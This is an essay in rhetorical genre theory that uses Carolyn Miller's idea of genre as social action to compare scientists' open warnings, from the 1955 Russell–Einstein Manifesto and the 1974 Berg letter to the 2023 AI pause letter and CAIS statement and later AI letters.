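# Carolyn Miller's theory of genre and scientists' open letters on AI risk

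## What Miller means by a genre

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement (the CAIS statement) that the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Well-known AI researchers signed both, and people often group the two as scientists' open letters on AI risk. But only the pause letter makes an argument and a specific demand, and the CAIS statement has no named addressee. What, if anything, makes them the same kind of text?

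In rhetoric, the study of how people use language to act on one another, a genre is a kind of text. The American rhetorician Carolyn R. Miller defined genres in *Genre as Social Action* (1984) as "typified rhetorical actions based in recurrent situations", whereas most people use the word to sort novels and films by their features. On her account, a speech is a eulogy because people see a death as an occasion for praising the dead and see the speech as doing that. The article went through four revisions before the *Quarterly Journal of Speech* accepted it, and by 2014 it had long been the most cited piece in the journal's history, according to NC State's *Prof's Pioneering Work Hailed* (2014). None of Miller's studies of genre deals with the AI letters, so applying her theory to them goes beyond what she has claimed. But the theory grew out of a similar puzzle, about a large set of government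 documents that all had the same name.

### The need behind a text

Miller started from Lloyd Bitzer, who argued in *The Rhetorical Situation* (1968, reprinted 1992) that situations produce speeches much as questions produce answers. For Bitzer, a rhetorical situation is a set of people, events, objects and relations containing an exigence, "an imperfection marked by urgency", that speech or writing could help to remedy. Winter is an exigence but not a rhetorical one, because speech cannot change it. A problem that someone can fix alone with a tool is not rhetorical either. Air pollution is, because reducing it takes public awareness and indignation, which speech can arouse. The situation also contains an audience, meaning only those people whom discourse can influence and who can then bring about the change, and constraints, which are the beliefs, facts, traditions and interests that bear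 on what the audience decides.

Bitzer's best example is the assassination of President Kennedy. Anyone could have predicted the news reports, then the explanations, the eulogies and the assurances that power would pass in an orderly way. He concluded from such examples that the situation controls the response, and that an exigence is an objective, publicly observable fact that a critic can check. He did allow that speakers may be unsure whether words will help. A lawyer who suspects that the higher court will reject an appeal, for example, may still file it because the matter is urgent and the appeal might succeed.

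Richard Vatz, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, replied in 1973 that Bitzer had the relation backwards. In *The Myth of the Rhetorical Situation*, Vatz wrote that the world offers endless events, and a speaker first picks some of them out, which makes them salient, and then chooses words that give them a meaning. He argued that Soviet missiles in Cuba became a crisis in 1962 mainly because Kennedy went on television and announced one, while the prospect of a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in 1970 did not become a crisis because President Nixon chose not to make it one. The comparison is loose, since missiles and a possible base differ in more than their publicity, but Vatz's conclusion does not depend on it. If speakers choose what to make salient, they are responsible for the alarm they raise and cannot plead that the situation required them to speak.

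A reader who follows Bitzer would judge a warning about AI by whether the danger is real, while one who follows Vatz would ask who made the danger prominent and why.

Bawarshi and Reiff (2010), in *Genre in Rhetorical and Sociological Traditions*, explain that Miller kept Bitzer's remark that situations recur but dropped the idea that a situation is a material fact. People have to interpret their circumstances before they can act in them, and they learn how to interpret from other people. For Miller, an exigence is "an objectified social need", which people recognise together and come to treat as simply there. A fact is not an exigence until people see it as calling for something. A private wish is not an exigence either, and here Miller differs from Vatz, with his lone speaker. Kennedy could announce a crisis in 1962 because his audience already shared an idea of what a crisis is and what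 a president does in one.

Miller's theory does not settle whether a recognised need is well founded. People can agree that a danger calls for a warning and be wrong about the danger. The theory can still explain why the warning made sense to those who wrote and read it. In Dryer's interview with Miller, *The Fact That I Could Write About It Made Me Think It Was Real* (2015), she recalled that one of the journal's reviewers called her section on exigence irrelevant to genre, while another singled it out as sensible.

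### How situations come to recur

No two situations are physically alike. Two funerals, for example, have different dead, mourners and weather. So if a genre is a response to a recurring situation, what recurs must be something other than the physical event. Miller drew her explanation from the sociologist Alfred Schutz, who used the word "typification" for how people treat a new situation as another case of a type they already know.

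The letter of recommendation, one of Miller's own examples of a genre, shows the steps. A former student asks a teacher for help with a job application. The teacher has never dealt with this combination of student, job and employer, so she first has to decide what sort of situation she is in. She draws on what Schutz called a stock of knowledge, the rules and recipes she has learned from other people and from her own past. She finds a type that fits, a request to vouch for someone, and ignores the differences that don't matter. The type includes a course of action. To help the student get the job, she should write to the employer, explain how she knows the candidate and describe the candidate's work. The employer knows the same type and so recognizes the letter as a recommendation. Afterwards all three have one more instance in their stock of knowledge, and the next request will seem more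 familiar.

When no type in the stock fits, people improvise, and a solution that works can become a new type. Bawarshi and Reiff take this part of Schutz's theory as the model for how new genres appear.

Miller concluded that people create recurrence. In a passage that Winck quotes in the glossary entry *Recurrence*, she wrote that "what recurs is not a material situation" but "our construal of a type". The process is circular, because people who know the genre see the situation as one that calls for it, and each time they respond with the genre, they make the situation look more like a standard one. Bitzer had noticed part of this when he observed that an established tradition of inaugural addresses limits what the next president can say.

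For Miller, recurrence lies in how the people who write and read the texts construe events. If a critic's own construal were enough, the critic could declare almost any two situations to be of the same type. A critic who claims that two situations are the same therefore needs evidence from those writers and readers, such as the precedents writers invoke, the names readers use, and the replies they think appropriate.

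### Form, substance and action

Miller opened the 1984 article by noting that critics had defined genres inconsistently, by the strategies or forms of the texts, by audience, by mode of thinking and by situation. Form (how a text is arranged and worded) had been used longest in teaching. Textbooks sorted all prose into description, exposition, narrative and argument, a scheme that Miller described to Dryer as "completely situationless, audienceless". It puts a witness statement and a bedtime story in the same category, since both can be narratives. Substance (what a text says) is also inadequate on its own, since a research article, a charity appeal and an insurance policy can all concern cancer. In her later review, *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, Miller quoted the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov on the general problem that one can always find some property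 two texts share, but there may be no point in calling the result a genre.

The critics Karlyn Kohrs Campbell and Kathleen Hall Jamieson had come closer to Miller's view. They described a genre as a constellation of forms that each appear elsewhere too, held together by an "internal dynamic". Miller explained this dynamic using speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats some utterances, such as "I promise", as actions. She proposed that a genre is a speech act on the scale of a whole text. Its form and substance fuse into an action that readers can recognise.

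Miller's list of genres includes the ransom note. Its substance is that the sender has the family's daughter and wants money. Its form is short and anonymous, with a sum, a place and a deadline. An invoice also demands a sum by a date, and an informer's tip may also be unsigned. But when a family whose child is missing reads all of these elements together, they amount to extortion, and the note is still a ransom note if nobody pays.

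Miller also placed genre in a hierarchy of meaning. At each level, form and substance combine into something meaningful, which then serves as the substance for the level above. Single speech acts are near the bottom, whole ways of life near the top, and genre about halfway. She told Dryer that she likes this part of the article least and does not know how anyone could establish whether the whole hierarchy holds, but the idea that form and substance fuse does not depend on it.

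Critics in speech departments studied presidents and other accomplished orators, while Miller taught technical writing. She wanted to count what she called homely discourse, such as the ransom note, the user manual, the progress report and the white paper, alongside the eulogy and the sermon. A type of discourse qualifies as a genre if the people who use it recognise it and know what it is for. Ten years later, Miller wrote that she had been urging scholars to attend to "ethnocategories of discourse", the types that a community itself works with, rather than theoretically tidy classifications. When a type of discourse acquires a name within a community, Miller and her student Dawn Shepherd wrote in *Blogging as Social Action* (2004), "that's a good sign that it's functioning as a genre". Because genres depend on the communities that use them, nobody can draw up a complete list. Genres overlap,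 and they change and decay with the practices they belong to.

A genre also connects what one person wants with what a community recognises as needing to be done. The teacher who writes the recommendation may be fond of the student, want a favour from the employer, or want the student to leave, but the public purpose of a recommendation is to vouch for someone. By taking up that purpose, she turns a private motive into an act that strangers can understand and respond to. Miller wrote that in learning a genre we learn "what ends we may have", such as eulogising, apologising, or recommending one person to another. A socially recognised need also gives people a reason to act that they might not have found on their own.

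### The Environmental Impact Statement

Miller developed the theory while trying to understand why one kind of official document worked so badly. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write an Environmental Impact Statement for any major project or decision that would substantially change the environment people live in. Agencies had produced about 10,000 statements by 1975, and by the end of 1977 they had faced 938 lawsuits under the Act. Officials, scientists, environmental lawyers and developers each wanted something different from the statements, and all complained that they lacked the detail needed for a decision but were also too long and full of uninterpreted data.

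Miller concluded in her dissertation, which covered the first five years of the Act, that the statements were not a genre in the rhetorical sense, even though Congress had given them a name and a well-defined situation and the texts shared a standard form. She wrote that they had "no coherent pragmatic force", for two reasons. First, readers in science, law and administration brought different expectations to the statements, so there was no agreed way to interpret them. Second, their substance conflicted with their form. Environmental science deals in judgements of probability, but the required form called for objectivity and numbers. Agency officials also wrote from bureaucratic habits of thought that fit poorly with the environmental values behind the law.

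The lawsuits are weaker evidence for this verdict than their number suggests. People who want to stop a dam will sue over any document the law lets them challenge. Miller also noted that the court decisions helped to refine what the Act required, so some of the 938 cases may have been part of a genre taking shape. The mismatch between probabilistic science and a form that required certainty is better evidence, because it concerns what the texts could coherently do.

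The verdict is also hard to reconcile with Miller's principle that genres belong to their users. The users of these documents had a name for them and could recognise one. Miller answers that recognising the label is different from recognising a shared action, and here the users disagreed about what the document was for. That is reasonable, but it lets the critic overrule the community's own vocabulary. Miller later became less keen to do this, telling Dryer in 2015 that she was "not so interested now" in deciding what is or is not a genre, and more interested in what members of a community take their genres to be, and why.

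The 1984 article does pronounce, and it sets out three ways in which a claim that some texts form a genre can fail:

- **Likeness.** The texts are too unlike in form and substance. Critics seldom propose a genre without some visible resemblance, so few claims fall here.
- **Shared situation.** The texts have only part of a situation in common, perhaps an audience or a topic, and no need that people recognise together. Each text then serves its author's private purpose. Bitzer imagined a man who writes eulogies for people who never existed. They might have every feature of a eulogy, and yet they answer no situation.
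- **Coherent action.** The texts are alike and the situation recurs, but readers cannot take the texts as doing any one thing. This is where the Environmental Impact Statement failed.

### Blogs, and the difference between a genre and a medium

Twenty years after the article, Miller used its method again, with Shepherd, to find out why blogs had spread so quickly. They examined the cultural context in which blogs arose, their content, their form, the exigence behind them and the action they perform. Miller later wrote that the study was out of date before it appeared, because it described only the personal blog. In a follow-up, *Questions for genre theory from the blogosphere* (2009), they examined the same five aspects of a newer type, the public-affairs blog.

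| | Personal blog | Public-affairs blog |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Culture of confession, celebrity and commerce | Wars, attacks and disasters; deregulated and consolidated media; new technology; celebrity culture continuing |
| Content | The writer's own life, with an air of immediacy and personality | News, political opinion and exhortation, still with personality |
| Form | Short, frequent, dated entries, newest first, with links and commentary | The same |
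| Exigence | A need to cultivate and validate the self | News turned into a corporate commodity; loss of public engagement; a sense of political impotence |
| Action | Self-disclosure and self-construction | Public engagement and taking part in a community |

The row for form is the most revealing, because someone who classified blogs by form would have found a single genre and missed that the two types meet different needs and do different things. The distinction began with a telephone survey of 233 bloggers by the Pew Internet and American Life Project in 2005–06. Thirty-seven per cent wrote mostly about their own lives and 11 per cent about politics and government; 52 per cent said they wrote for themselves and 33 per cent for an audience. Miller and Shepherd concluded that the blog is a medium, a technology that can carry several genres. They had taken it for a genre because personal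 blogging came first and suited the technology so well that the two were hard to tell apart.

A common name is a good sign of a genre, as they had said in 2004, but it can turn out to name a medium. Miller's review mentions a much older case, the letter, to which the rhetorician Charles Bazerman traced paper currency, patents, wills, petitions and the scientific article. "Open letter" could also name a medium, since people publish open letters to resign, settle a quarrel or back a candidate too. If it does, the label shared by the pause letter and the CAIS statement is weak evidence that they belong to the same genre, and the case has to rest on the need they answer and on what they do.

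## Earlier scientists' warnings and the situation they share

Long before 2023, scientists were warning people about technologies they had helped to create. By Miller's test, those warnings belong to the same genre as the AI letters only if the people involved recognised the same need each time. Two are close enough to the AI letters to test in detail: a 1955 warning about the hydrogen bomb and a 1974 warning about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species.

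### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than expected, and fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew developed radiation sickness and one of them died. The historians Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note that the arms race had moved to hydrogen bombs quickly and in secret, and that the accident made fallout a worldwide concern. So the danger existed before people recognised a need to act on it, as Miller would expect, although Bitzer could reply that it took a physical event to make them see it.

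The physicist Joseph Rotblat had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the war. That April, he told British television viewers that a hydrogen bomb produced 1,000 times the heat and blast of the Hiroshima bomb but little more radioactivity. Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that measurements from the *Lucky Dragon* later convinced him he had misinformed viewers, because the radioactivity had increased by nearly as much as the blast. He kept the philosopher Bertrand Russell informed of his findings. According to Butcher and Hill (2011), the BBC wanted Russell to discuss nuclear questions again and suggested that he debate a popular footballer. Russell refused, and on 23 December 1954 he gave a radio talk, "Man's Peril", to an audience of six to seven million. The physicist Max Born, one of the scientists who then wrote to him, urged a joint statement.

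Russell took the plan to Albert Einstein, who asked him to write the text. On 18 April 1955 Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced that Einstein had died. Einstein's letter agreeing to sign was waiting at Russell's hotel. Russell had proposed fifteen other signatories, and McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* records that only five signed. Niels Bohr and Otto Hahn did not, nor did the candidates from the Soviet Union, China and India. As Rotblat remembered it, Russell cared more about political balance than about Nobel Prizes, so this was a setback. He ended up with eleven names, including nine Nobel laureates. Only Leopold Infeld, from Poland, lived in a Communist country.

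The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a member of the Communist Party, negotiated over the wording of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) through go-betweens, and three footnotes record some of the disagreement. To the question of whether mankind shall renounce war, Joliot-Curie added "as a means of settling differences between States", which excludes revolutions and civil wars from the renunciation. The American geneticist Herman Muller specified that any reduction of armaments must be balanced.

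The signatories nevertheless wrote that they were speaking as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", and not for any nation or creed. They promised to avoid any word that would appeal to one group more than another. Russell had chosen people from different countries and political camps so that together they could say they spoke for no single one. The list of names was therefore part of the argument, since readers who doubted the claim to speak for humanity could check who had signed. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* mentions hostile responses, some from scientists who had declined to sign.

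Russell reused much of the broadcast but changed its ending. In 1954 he had told listeners that if they could not forget their quarrels, "nothing lies before you but universal death". In the version for signature, he changed this to "the risk of universal death". The new wording fits the rest of the text, where the signatories concede that nobody knows how far the fallout would spread and that no expert calls the worst results certain. They argued that a possible end to the human race was reason enough to act. They added that, as far as they had found, experts' views depended on knowledge and not on politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". This claim about experts is the weakest step in their argument because they gave no names or numbers, so a reader could not tell whether they had consulted any less gloomy experts.

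Their request was mild compared with the danger. They invited scientists to meet at a conference and adopt a resolution, which the public could also support. The resolution urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, observes that the text moves quickly from the abolition of war to a moderate appeal to leaders and gives ordinary people little to do. The text does not ask for an end to nuclear tests, although Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, say the signatories called for one. The signatories would have welcomed an agreement to give up hydrogen bombs, but only as a first step, because they expected both sides to start making them again as soon as war broke out.

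Russell released the manifesto on 9 July 1955 at Caxton Hall in London. He had booked a small room because he feared that few journalists would come, but had to move to the largest. Within days the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for the conference at his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Some of the organisers suspected a hoax, since British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate. They planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising made that impossible. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, and the conferences that followed shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. McMaster University credits them with a crucial role in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but Kraft and colleagues regard scientists' influence on arms policy as hard to measure.

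### The Berg letter

The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to work with recombinant DNA containing genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out the danger and held off. Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Biologists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, researchers were writing to ask for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" that some of them wanted to do the same work he had given up.

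On 26 July 1974 *Science* published a letter from Berg and ten other members of an Academy committee. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to form toxins, that they did not already have;
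- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The signatories asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile experiments. Several of them would have to give up experiments of their own, since the letter cites work by four of them, including Cohen and Boyer, as examples of the new technique.

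Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers, and required weakened bacteria for some of the work. Legislators proposed various controls, but none became law. Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

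That outcome does not settle whether the letter was an overreaction, because biologists gained the experience while working under the guidelines. They complied because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money, and because they were used to taking guidance from its committees. In 2023 the leading AI laboratories had no common funder with that kind of power over them.

### Two hard cases

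In 1939 Einstein, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, sent President Roosevelt a private letter about German nuclear progress. *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, in Teaching Social Studies, recounts that the letter urged the government to support American research and that the Manhattan Project followed. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. The army classified the petition, and the public did not see it until long after the war.

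On Miller's terms, the 1939 letter falls outside the group because it answers a different need. Einstein and Szilard saw a need to keep up with a rival, and the letter advised a president to act faster. The signatories of 1955, 1974 and 2023 asked people to hold back or take more care. Publishing the 1939 letter in a newspaper would not have changed its classification. Sorting by topic and author, however, would put it with the 1955 manifesto, which Einstein also signed.

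The petition is harder to exclude, because its signatories had built the technology, feared what others would do with it, and asked for restraint. But it was secret and needed to reach only one reader, so it is closer to advice from staff to a superior than to a public warning. In contrast, the manifesto's signatories wrote that the general public, and even many people in authority, had not realised what a nuclear war would involve, so a secret document would not have served their purpose. Nor could the 1974 committee have reached biologists in every country through a classified memorandum.

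### Who speaks, and to whom

The texts of 1955 and 1974 differ from each other at least as much as the two AI letters do. The last row of the table lists what Bitzer would call constraints.

| | Manifesto (1955) | Berg letter (1974) | Pause letter (2023) | CAIS statement (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | War with hydrogen bombs, which might end the human race | New infectious DNA that might spread among people, animals and plants | AI systems that nobody can reliably control | Human extinction from AI |
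| Who speaks | Ten scientists and a philosopher, as human beings | Eleven scientists on an Academy committee, some of them doing the work | AI researchers, executives and thousands of others | AI researchers, other public figures and heads of leading AI companies |
| Who is addressed | Scientists, the public and governments | Biologists everywhere; the NIH director | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories refuse | Nobody by name |
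| What limits the speakers | No control of the weapons; need for support on both sides of the Cold War | Little evidence; no power to compel; loss of useful experiments | No control of most of the laboratories; competition between them | Competition between companies; signatories who might not agree on a remedy |

The table gives some support to the idea that the pause letter descends from the 1974 Berg letter and the CAIS statement from the 1955 manifesto. The pause letter and the Berg letter both ask the people doing the work to stop part of it for a time, while the CAIS statement and the manifesto warn the world.

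But the pairing is based on whom the texts address, and it reverses when they are compared by who signed them. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues asked others to join them in deferring some experiments. The pause letter was mostly a request from people outside the leading laboratories to people inside them, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. In that respect its signatories resemble those of 1955, who did not control the bombs. The heads of the same three companies did sign the CAIS statement. Like Cohen and Boyer, they were warning about their own work, but unlike them, they did not commit in the text to deferring any of it.

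The signatures of company heads also raise a difficulty for Bitzer's idea of a rhetorical need, which excludes problems that someone can fix alone. A chief executive who fears a technology could stop building it, so a reader may reasonably ask why he is signing a statement. The best answer is that no company can remove the danger alone, because its competitors would carry on. Removing it takes joint action, which only persuasion can bring about. Berg was in much the same position after he gave up his own experiment and found others planning it. His example also shows that an individual can hold back first and then appeal to others, though he was risking a line of research rather than a company.

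Such signatures may also make the warning more credible. The signatories of 1955 asked readers to trust that the best-informed experts were the most worried, while in 2023 readers could see that some of the best-informed people had signed. Those people also had money and influence at stake in AI, whereas most of Russell's signatories had neither at stake in hydrogen bombs.

### How general a situation can be

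Whether nuclear, biological and AI warnings answer the same need depends on how broadly that need is described. Anne Freadman, a genre scholar at the University of Melbourne, raised this general problem in an exchange with Miller in 2020. Neither was writing about scientists' warnings, but the argument applies to them directly.

Freadman (2020), in *A Tardy Uptake*, objected that Miller uses exigence in two ways. It defines the genre, so it has to stay the same from one use to the next, but it also describes the occasion for speaking, which the speaker is trying to change. Freadman argued that building a fixed need into a genre would lock the genre into particular contexts. Yet people constantly move genres into new settings and mix them, which changes what the genres do.

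Freadman proposed replacing exigence with two other terms. A *jurisdiction* is the social sphere that gives a genre its place and its rules, much as a legal system determines which court may hear which cases. A *ceremony* is the sequence of acts that admits a speaker to an occasion, such as the welcome and introduction before a guest lecture. She sees a genre as a stock of resources that people apply as lawyers apply precedents, where each new case can extend what the precedent covers.

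Miller (2020), in *Exercising Genres*, replied that exigence does both jobs and that the ambiguity is useful. People recognise a recurring situation at a certain level of generality, so its contexts need only be "related-enough to count as recurrence". A eulogy can be given in a church, in an office or on a gang-controlled street corner, if those present recognise the need for one. No use of a genre exactly repeats an earlier one, so the need shifts a little each time. If the context and function change enough, people may come to agree that it is a new genre. The old genre may survive inside the new one as a gesture, a passage that alludes to the earlier kind of text.

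If a need were tied to the context in which it first arose, warnings about the three subjects could not share one. The manifesto answered a need to prevent war between two armed blocs, and no letter about plasmids or language models could answer that. Miller's reply allows a broader description, in which specialists see that a technology might do enormous harm, others have not grasped this, and people must take care before anyone can prove how bad it would be. The manifesto, the Berg letter and both AI letters fit this description, and the 1939 letter does not. But the 1945 petition also fits, and a doctor's warning about a new drug might too. A description this broad can cover almost anything, so it matters that Miller also requires the people involved to see the cases as related.

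There is some evidence that they do. Time compared the 1974 Berg letter to a 1939 appeal in which a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. That appeal is a better precedent for the Berg letter than Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, because it was also addressed to the people doing the work. The pause letter quotes principles from a 2017 AI conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The CAIS statement compares the danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't refer to earlier warnings about them. Berg and colleagues mentioned no nuclear precedent and traced their concern to a meeting of biologists the year before. The links to 1974 are therefore better documented than any between 1974 and 1955.

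In Freadman's terms, the people behind the pause letter could borrow the moratorium from biology as a resource, but not its jurisdiction. The idea of a shared need misses this difference. Berg's committee wrote on behalf of a body of the National Academy, to colleagues whose main funder could enforce the result. The Future of Life Institute had no such standing with the AI laboratories. Miller answers that people can recognise the same need in more than one social sphere. This is right, but it leaves open whether the pause letter is another request of the 1974 kind or a new sort of text that alludes to one.

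Charles Bazerman's *Always Already in Flux* (2020), part of the same debate, suggests why readers might disagree about this. Bazerman wrote that genres exist in what people attribute to texts, and that readers with different interests may assign the same text to different types. Close agreement on a text's type usually requires a great deal of social work and institutional power. In 1974 the Academy and the NIH supplied much of both. No organization could do so for AI in 2023, and a reader could take the pause letter for a moratorium, a petition or a publicity campaign.

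## What the AI letters say and why people signed them

The pause letter is about 600 words long, and the CAIS statement is 22. Miller's first test is whether texts are too unlike in form and substance to belong to the same genre. The result depends on what the writers do at each step of the pause letter and how many of those steps also appear in the CAIS statement, not on the texts' length.

### The pause letter

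The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by warning that AI systems that compete with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The same sentence cites research and admissions by the AI laboratories as evidence. A footnote lists twelve works, including a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a book by Max Tegmark, the institute's president. These writers fear very different things, so the footnote shows that many researchers are worried but not that they agree on a danger.

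The institute next wrote that nobody was planning for advanced AI with enough care, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand. It then asked four questions: should we let machines flood us with propaganda, should we automate away all the jobs, should we develop minds that might replace us, and should we risk losing control of civilisation? A reader who worried about only one of these dangers still had a reason to sign.

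The letter bases its request on OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. It replies, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI could therefore dispute only the timing. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote supports this standard by citing an international principle against "unreasonable safety risk", which is much less strict. The signatories also demanded new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, audits, liability and public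 money for safety research.

The signatories then reassured readers that they did not want to stop AI development in general, and that they looked forward to a "long AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems that already exist. They added that society has paused other dangerous technologies, and a footnote gives human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Eugenics is an odd choice, since people rejected it as wrong rather than stopping to make it safe. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which the footnote omits, would have been a closer precedent.

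The letter ends with the names of its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's page shows 31,810, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total above 50,000 within two months of publication. The institute (2023) reported that people had maliciously added false names before the launch and that it had since improved its checks, which may explain the lower figure.

### The 22-word statement

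The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes only the danger, the signatures and a weak request from these steps. Its signatories state that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but do not name anyone who should act on it. They offer no evidence, no complaint about the laboratories and no reassurance. The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" assumes the danger exists rather than asserting it.

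The names therefore have to serve as evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories' credentials at length, noting that three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and that some wrote the standard textbooks on AI.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also supplies part of what the statement leaves out. By writing "other societal-scale risks", the center put AI in a class of dangers that readers already accept. The comparison also hints at a remedy, because governments have health agencies and arms treaties for the other two. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that guardrails should come early because few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries could cooperate again as they had to reduce nuclear risks. The comparison makes the danger from AI feel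 familiar, but it gives no reason to think that danger likely. People had lived through pandemics and seen Hiroshima, but nobody has seen an AI come close to ending humanity.

The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which goes beyond the signed sentence. The signatories ranked AI as a priority but did not compare the odds of an AI catastrophe with those of nuclear war. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign because they believe even a small chance of so great a loss deserves attention.

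The two texts share just enough to pass the first test. In both, people with standing in a field sign a common text, warn of a danger to everyone, and ask for more care than the world is taking.

### Three more letters

A letter from 2015 shows that a text's layout does little to determine its genre. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) looks much more like the pause letter than the CAIS statement does. Both letters come from the same organisation and have several paragraphs of argument above a list of eminent names. But the 2015 letter is a research recommendation. It says that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It names no catastrophe and asks nobody to hold back. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun,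 then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The other two letters are shorter and more urgent. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* to 22 October 2025. Employees of leading AI companies followed with "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter's signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

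| Letter | Danger | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | Unspecified "pitfalls" | Research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement of humans, loss of control | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority | No total published |
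| Superintelligence, October 2025 | From economic obsolescence to extinction (in the preface) | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 71,390 on the statement's page; 134,015 on the institute's main site |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI progress that outruns human understanding and control | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | 1,324 within a week |

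### What a demand costs in signatures

In *Open letter*, Tom Heskes, a data scientist and vice dean at Radboud University in the Netherlands, says he has noticed that cautious wording attracts more signatories than blunt wording, though a blunt letter can get its signatories a meeting with the whole executive board. The two letters of 2023 seem to fit this pattern. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter but the heads of the leading companies did not, while both groups signed the CAIS statement, which proposed no restrictions. Hendrycks told the New York Times that a menu of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message.

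Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason for disliking the pause letter. He told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. But that can't have been his whole objection, because the next month he signed the CAIS statement, which has no technical content. More likely, he objected because the pause letter, unlike the CAIS statement, would have limited what OpenAI could train.

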